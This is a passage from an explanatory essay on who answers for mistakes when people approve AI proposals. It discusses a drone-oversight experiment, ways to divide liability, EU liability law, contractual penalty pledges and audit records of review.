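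The argument generalizes too quickly from a particular error to all errors. A law firm may be unable to foresee that its software will read three months as thirteen in a certain lease, but it can foresee that the software will misread some leases. The firm chose to use the software, which leases to use it on, and how to check the results, and it can answer for those choices. The law also makes employers pay for their employees' negligence without proof that the employer was at fault. A legislature could apply a similar rule to AI, so that victims would get compensation even when nobody deserved blame.

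The gap is harder to close for judgement calls, because there is no error that a court could find negligent. The analyst who signs is answerable to the client even if the agent made the choice, and the trial of 50 analysts suggests that she might not mention the agent when she explains it. Learning beforehand that there was a choice helps the client more than looking for someone to blame afterwards.

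### How responsible overseers feel

One argument for putting a person in charge is that someone who feels responsible will take more care. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how a support system that restricts people's choices affects that feeling in *Don't blame me*. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and people had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one as unsafe.

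In the first nine emergencies, the AI never removed the correct action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so everyone had a failure to judge. People with only one available action felt clearly less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from each other. The one-action group also felt that they had caused less and known less. But they made the best decisions, because the one action left to them was usually correct.

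The restriction did not clearly shift responsibility to anyone else. Ratings of the developer stayed about the same across the groups. The paper's abstract reports no change in ratings of the AI, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

An approval screen with one recommendation resembles the one-action condition. People in that condition could reject the action, but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejecting was a "pseudo-choice" because doing nothing could not save the drone. A claims doctor who can only approve a refusal or leave the case in her queue may also feel that she has no real choice.

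The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how much others would blame them. The participants were also amateurs who risked nothing. The risk of losing her licence might keep a doctor's sense of responsibility high even with one button. If it doesn't, a hospital could end up with a doctor who is legally responsible for a decision she doesn't feel is hers.

### Dividing responsibility

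The reviewer, her employer and the AI supplier can all contribute to the same mistake. There are several principles for dividing responsibility among them.

| Principle | Who answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Whoever could have prevented the error | Each party can point to something another one controlled |
| Benefit | Whoever gains from faster or cheaper decisions | The party that profits may have been careful |
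| Capacity to detect failures | Whoever can see patterns across many cases | It may excuse a reviewer who ignored an obvious error |

Most people think it fair to hold whoever controlled a decision responsible for it, if that person had real control and not just the right to press "reject". Who benefited from the arrangement is a better guide to who should pay. An employer that saves the cost of nine reviewers by keeping one can afford to compensate people harmed when the remaining reviewer approves a wrong proposal.

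The ability to detect failures matters most when errors are rare. Suppose the lease software misreads the notice period in one lease out of 200. A lawyer who reviews 200 leases a year has about a 37% chance of not seeing the error that year, and if she does see it, she may think it's a fluke. A firm that handles 10,000 leases should have about 50 examples, and a supplier with 100 such customers should have about 5,000. The supplier can find and fix the fault most cheaply, but only if its customers report errors. If the lawyer alone is responsible, the supplier has little reason to ask for those reports.

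A workable division would let the client claim the whole loss from the firm, without having to work out who caused the error, and leave the firm to settle with the others. Within the firm, the lawyer would answer for errors she could have found with the time and documents she had. Her managers would answer for the workload, the choice of software and the failure to test the review. The supplier would answer for faults it knew about or should have found, unannounced changes to the model and false claims about accuracy.

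Suppose the AI reads three months' notice in a lease as thirteen, the lawyer signs off, and the client loses money. If the lawyer had half an hour and a link to the clause but never opened it, much of the fault is hers. If she had two minutes per lease, more of it belongs to the manager who set that pace. If the error began after an update that the supplier didn't announce, the firm has a good claim against the supplier.

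### What the law and contracts leave to the reviewer

The European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier by helping victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, letting courts presume that someone's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* finds no successor planned. The directive would not have covered many approved proposals anyway. Its introductory text excluded harm from a human decision that had merely taken an AI's advice into account, because the victim could trace that harm to a person.

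The new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Victims can ask a court to order disclosure of evidence, and the court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software could sue under the directive. But it mainly covers injury and property damage, so a company that loses money on a badly reviewed lease would still have to rely on its contract or on negligence.

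Contracts often shift the loss towards the user. Suppliers commonly disclaim the accuracy of what their AI produces, require customers to check it and cap what they will pay. Webb told the judge that a sales representative had assured him there was "no way" his firm's legal research tool could invent cases. He had also read the supplier's disclaimer about its accuracy, and he was fined despite the assurance. A firm with bargaining power should get such promises in writing, along with notice of model changes, access to logs and a liability cap related to the harm a mistake can do.

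#### A penalty large enough to show that the review is real

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* models how a contract could keep oversight effective. A client can't see whether a firm's reviewers can catch the AI's errors, and a firm with a nominal review can make the same promises as a careful one. The careful firm can set itself apart by pledging to pay a sum, *L*, if the work fails, because a firm that expects many failures would find that pledge too expensive.

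Suppose a firm pledges to pay a client *L* if the client proves that the work failed. Let *v* be the value of the work and *θ* the chance that the client can prove a failure. To compensate the client fully on average, *L* has to be at least *v*/*θ*, but it can't exceed what the firm can pay or what a court will enforce. If the work is worth $100,000 and the client can prove half of all failures, the pledge has to be at least $200,000. If the person checking the work uses the same AI model that produced it, the check may share the original work's errors, and failures become harder to prove. If *θ* drops to 35%, the pledge has to rise to about $286,000.

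A court that enforces pledges only up to the client's actual loss would cut both to $100,000, which is too little. Under English law, a court can enforce more if the clause protects a legitimate interest and isn't out of all proportion to it. The paper's main result is that a compensation-only rule can sustain itself. If courts allow only compensation, no firm can use a pledge to show that its review is real. Clients then don't pay for real review, and courts see no interest that deserves a larger sum. A more generous rule can also sustain itself, but it may collapse if insurers withdraw cover for long enough, because firms can then no longer back large pledges. It might not recover when the insurance returns.

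The model is a good explanation of why compensation alone may fail to support careful review. Its numbers are weak evidence about any actual market, though, because they come from assumptions calibrated to legal sources. According to the paper, no court is known to have recognised human oversight as an interest of this kind. The paper's author also runs a compliance consultancy. Even with these doubts, a smaller pledge is enough when failures are easier to prove. If records raise the client's chance of proving a failure from 50% to 80%, the necessary pledge falls from $200,000 to $125,000.

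### The record that makes responsibility traceable

Some courts already require part of such a record. The judge in *Hill v. Workday* has a standing order that requires anyone who uses AI for a filing to keep enough records, such as their prompts, to show that they followed his rules. Prompts help to show where an error came from, but not whether the person who signed the filing could have found it.

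| What to record | Example for one lease | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI proposed | "Sign", its reasons, the model version and the firm's instructions | Whether the AI made the error, and whether an update caused it |
| What the reviewer saw | The summary and the lease, but not the side letter | Whether she could have found the error |
| What she checked | Her first answer, the clauses she opened and what she changed | Whether she looked |
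| Who set the workload | The manager who assigned her 40 leases that day, and the latest catch rate | Whether the firm knew that the review was weak |

Organisations are most likely to leave out the last row, because it can implicate the people who design the log. Without it, the record contains the reviewer's every click and nothing about the manager, which would make it easier to turn the reviewer into a moral crumple zone. The file should therefore name whoever approved the staffing level as well as whoever approved the lease.

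The system should save the record at the time of the decision, in a form that neither the reviewer nor her manager can edit without leaving a trace. It should keep the record for as long as someone could bring a claim. The AI Act's minimum of six months for logs is far too short for a lease whose bad clause causes trouble after four years.

Detailed logs create risks because they contain confidential information and an opponent may obtain them in a lawsuit. A firm can limit these risks by restricting access and recording only what is relevant to the decision. It still needs to plant errors in some proposals to test whether reviewers catch them, because a log can't prove that anyone read what was on the screen.

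The reviewer needs a way to add her own notes to the record. If she writes "40 leases today, did not check the side letter" and sends the case back, the firm has to decide whether to give her more time or accept the risk. If a manager then tells her to approve it anyway, his instruction belongs in the file next to her signature.
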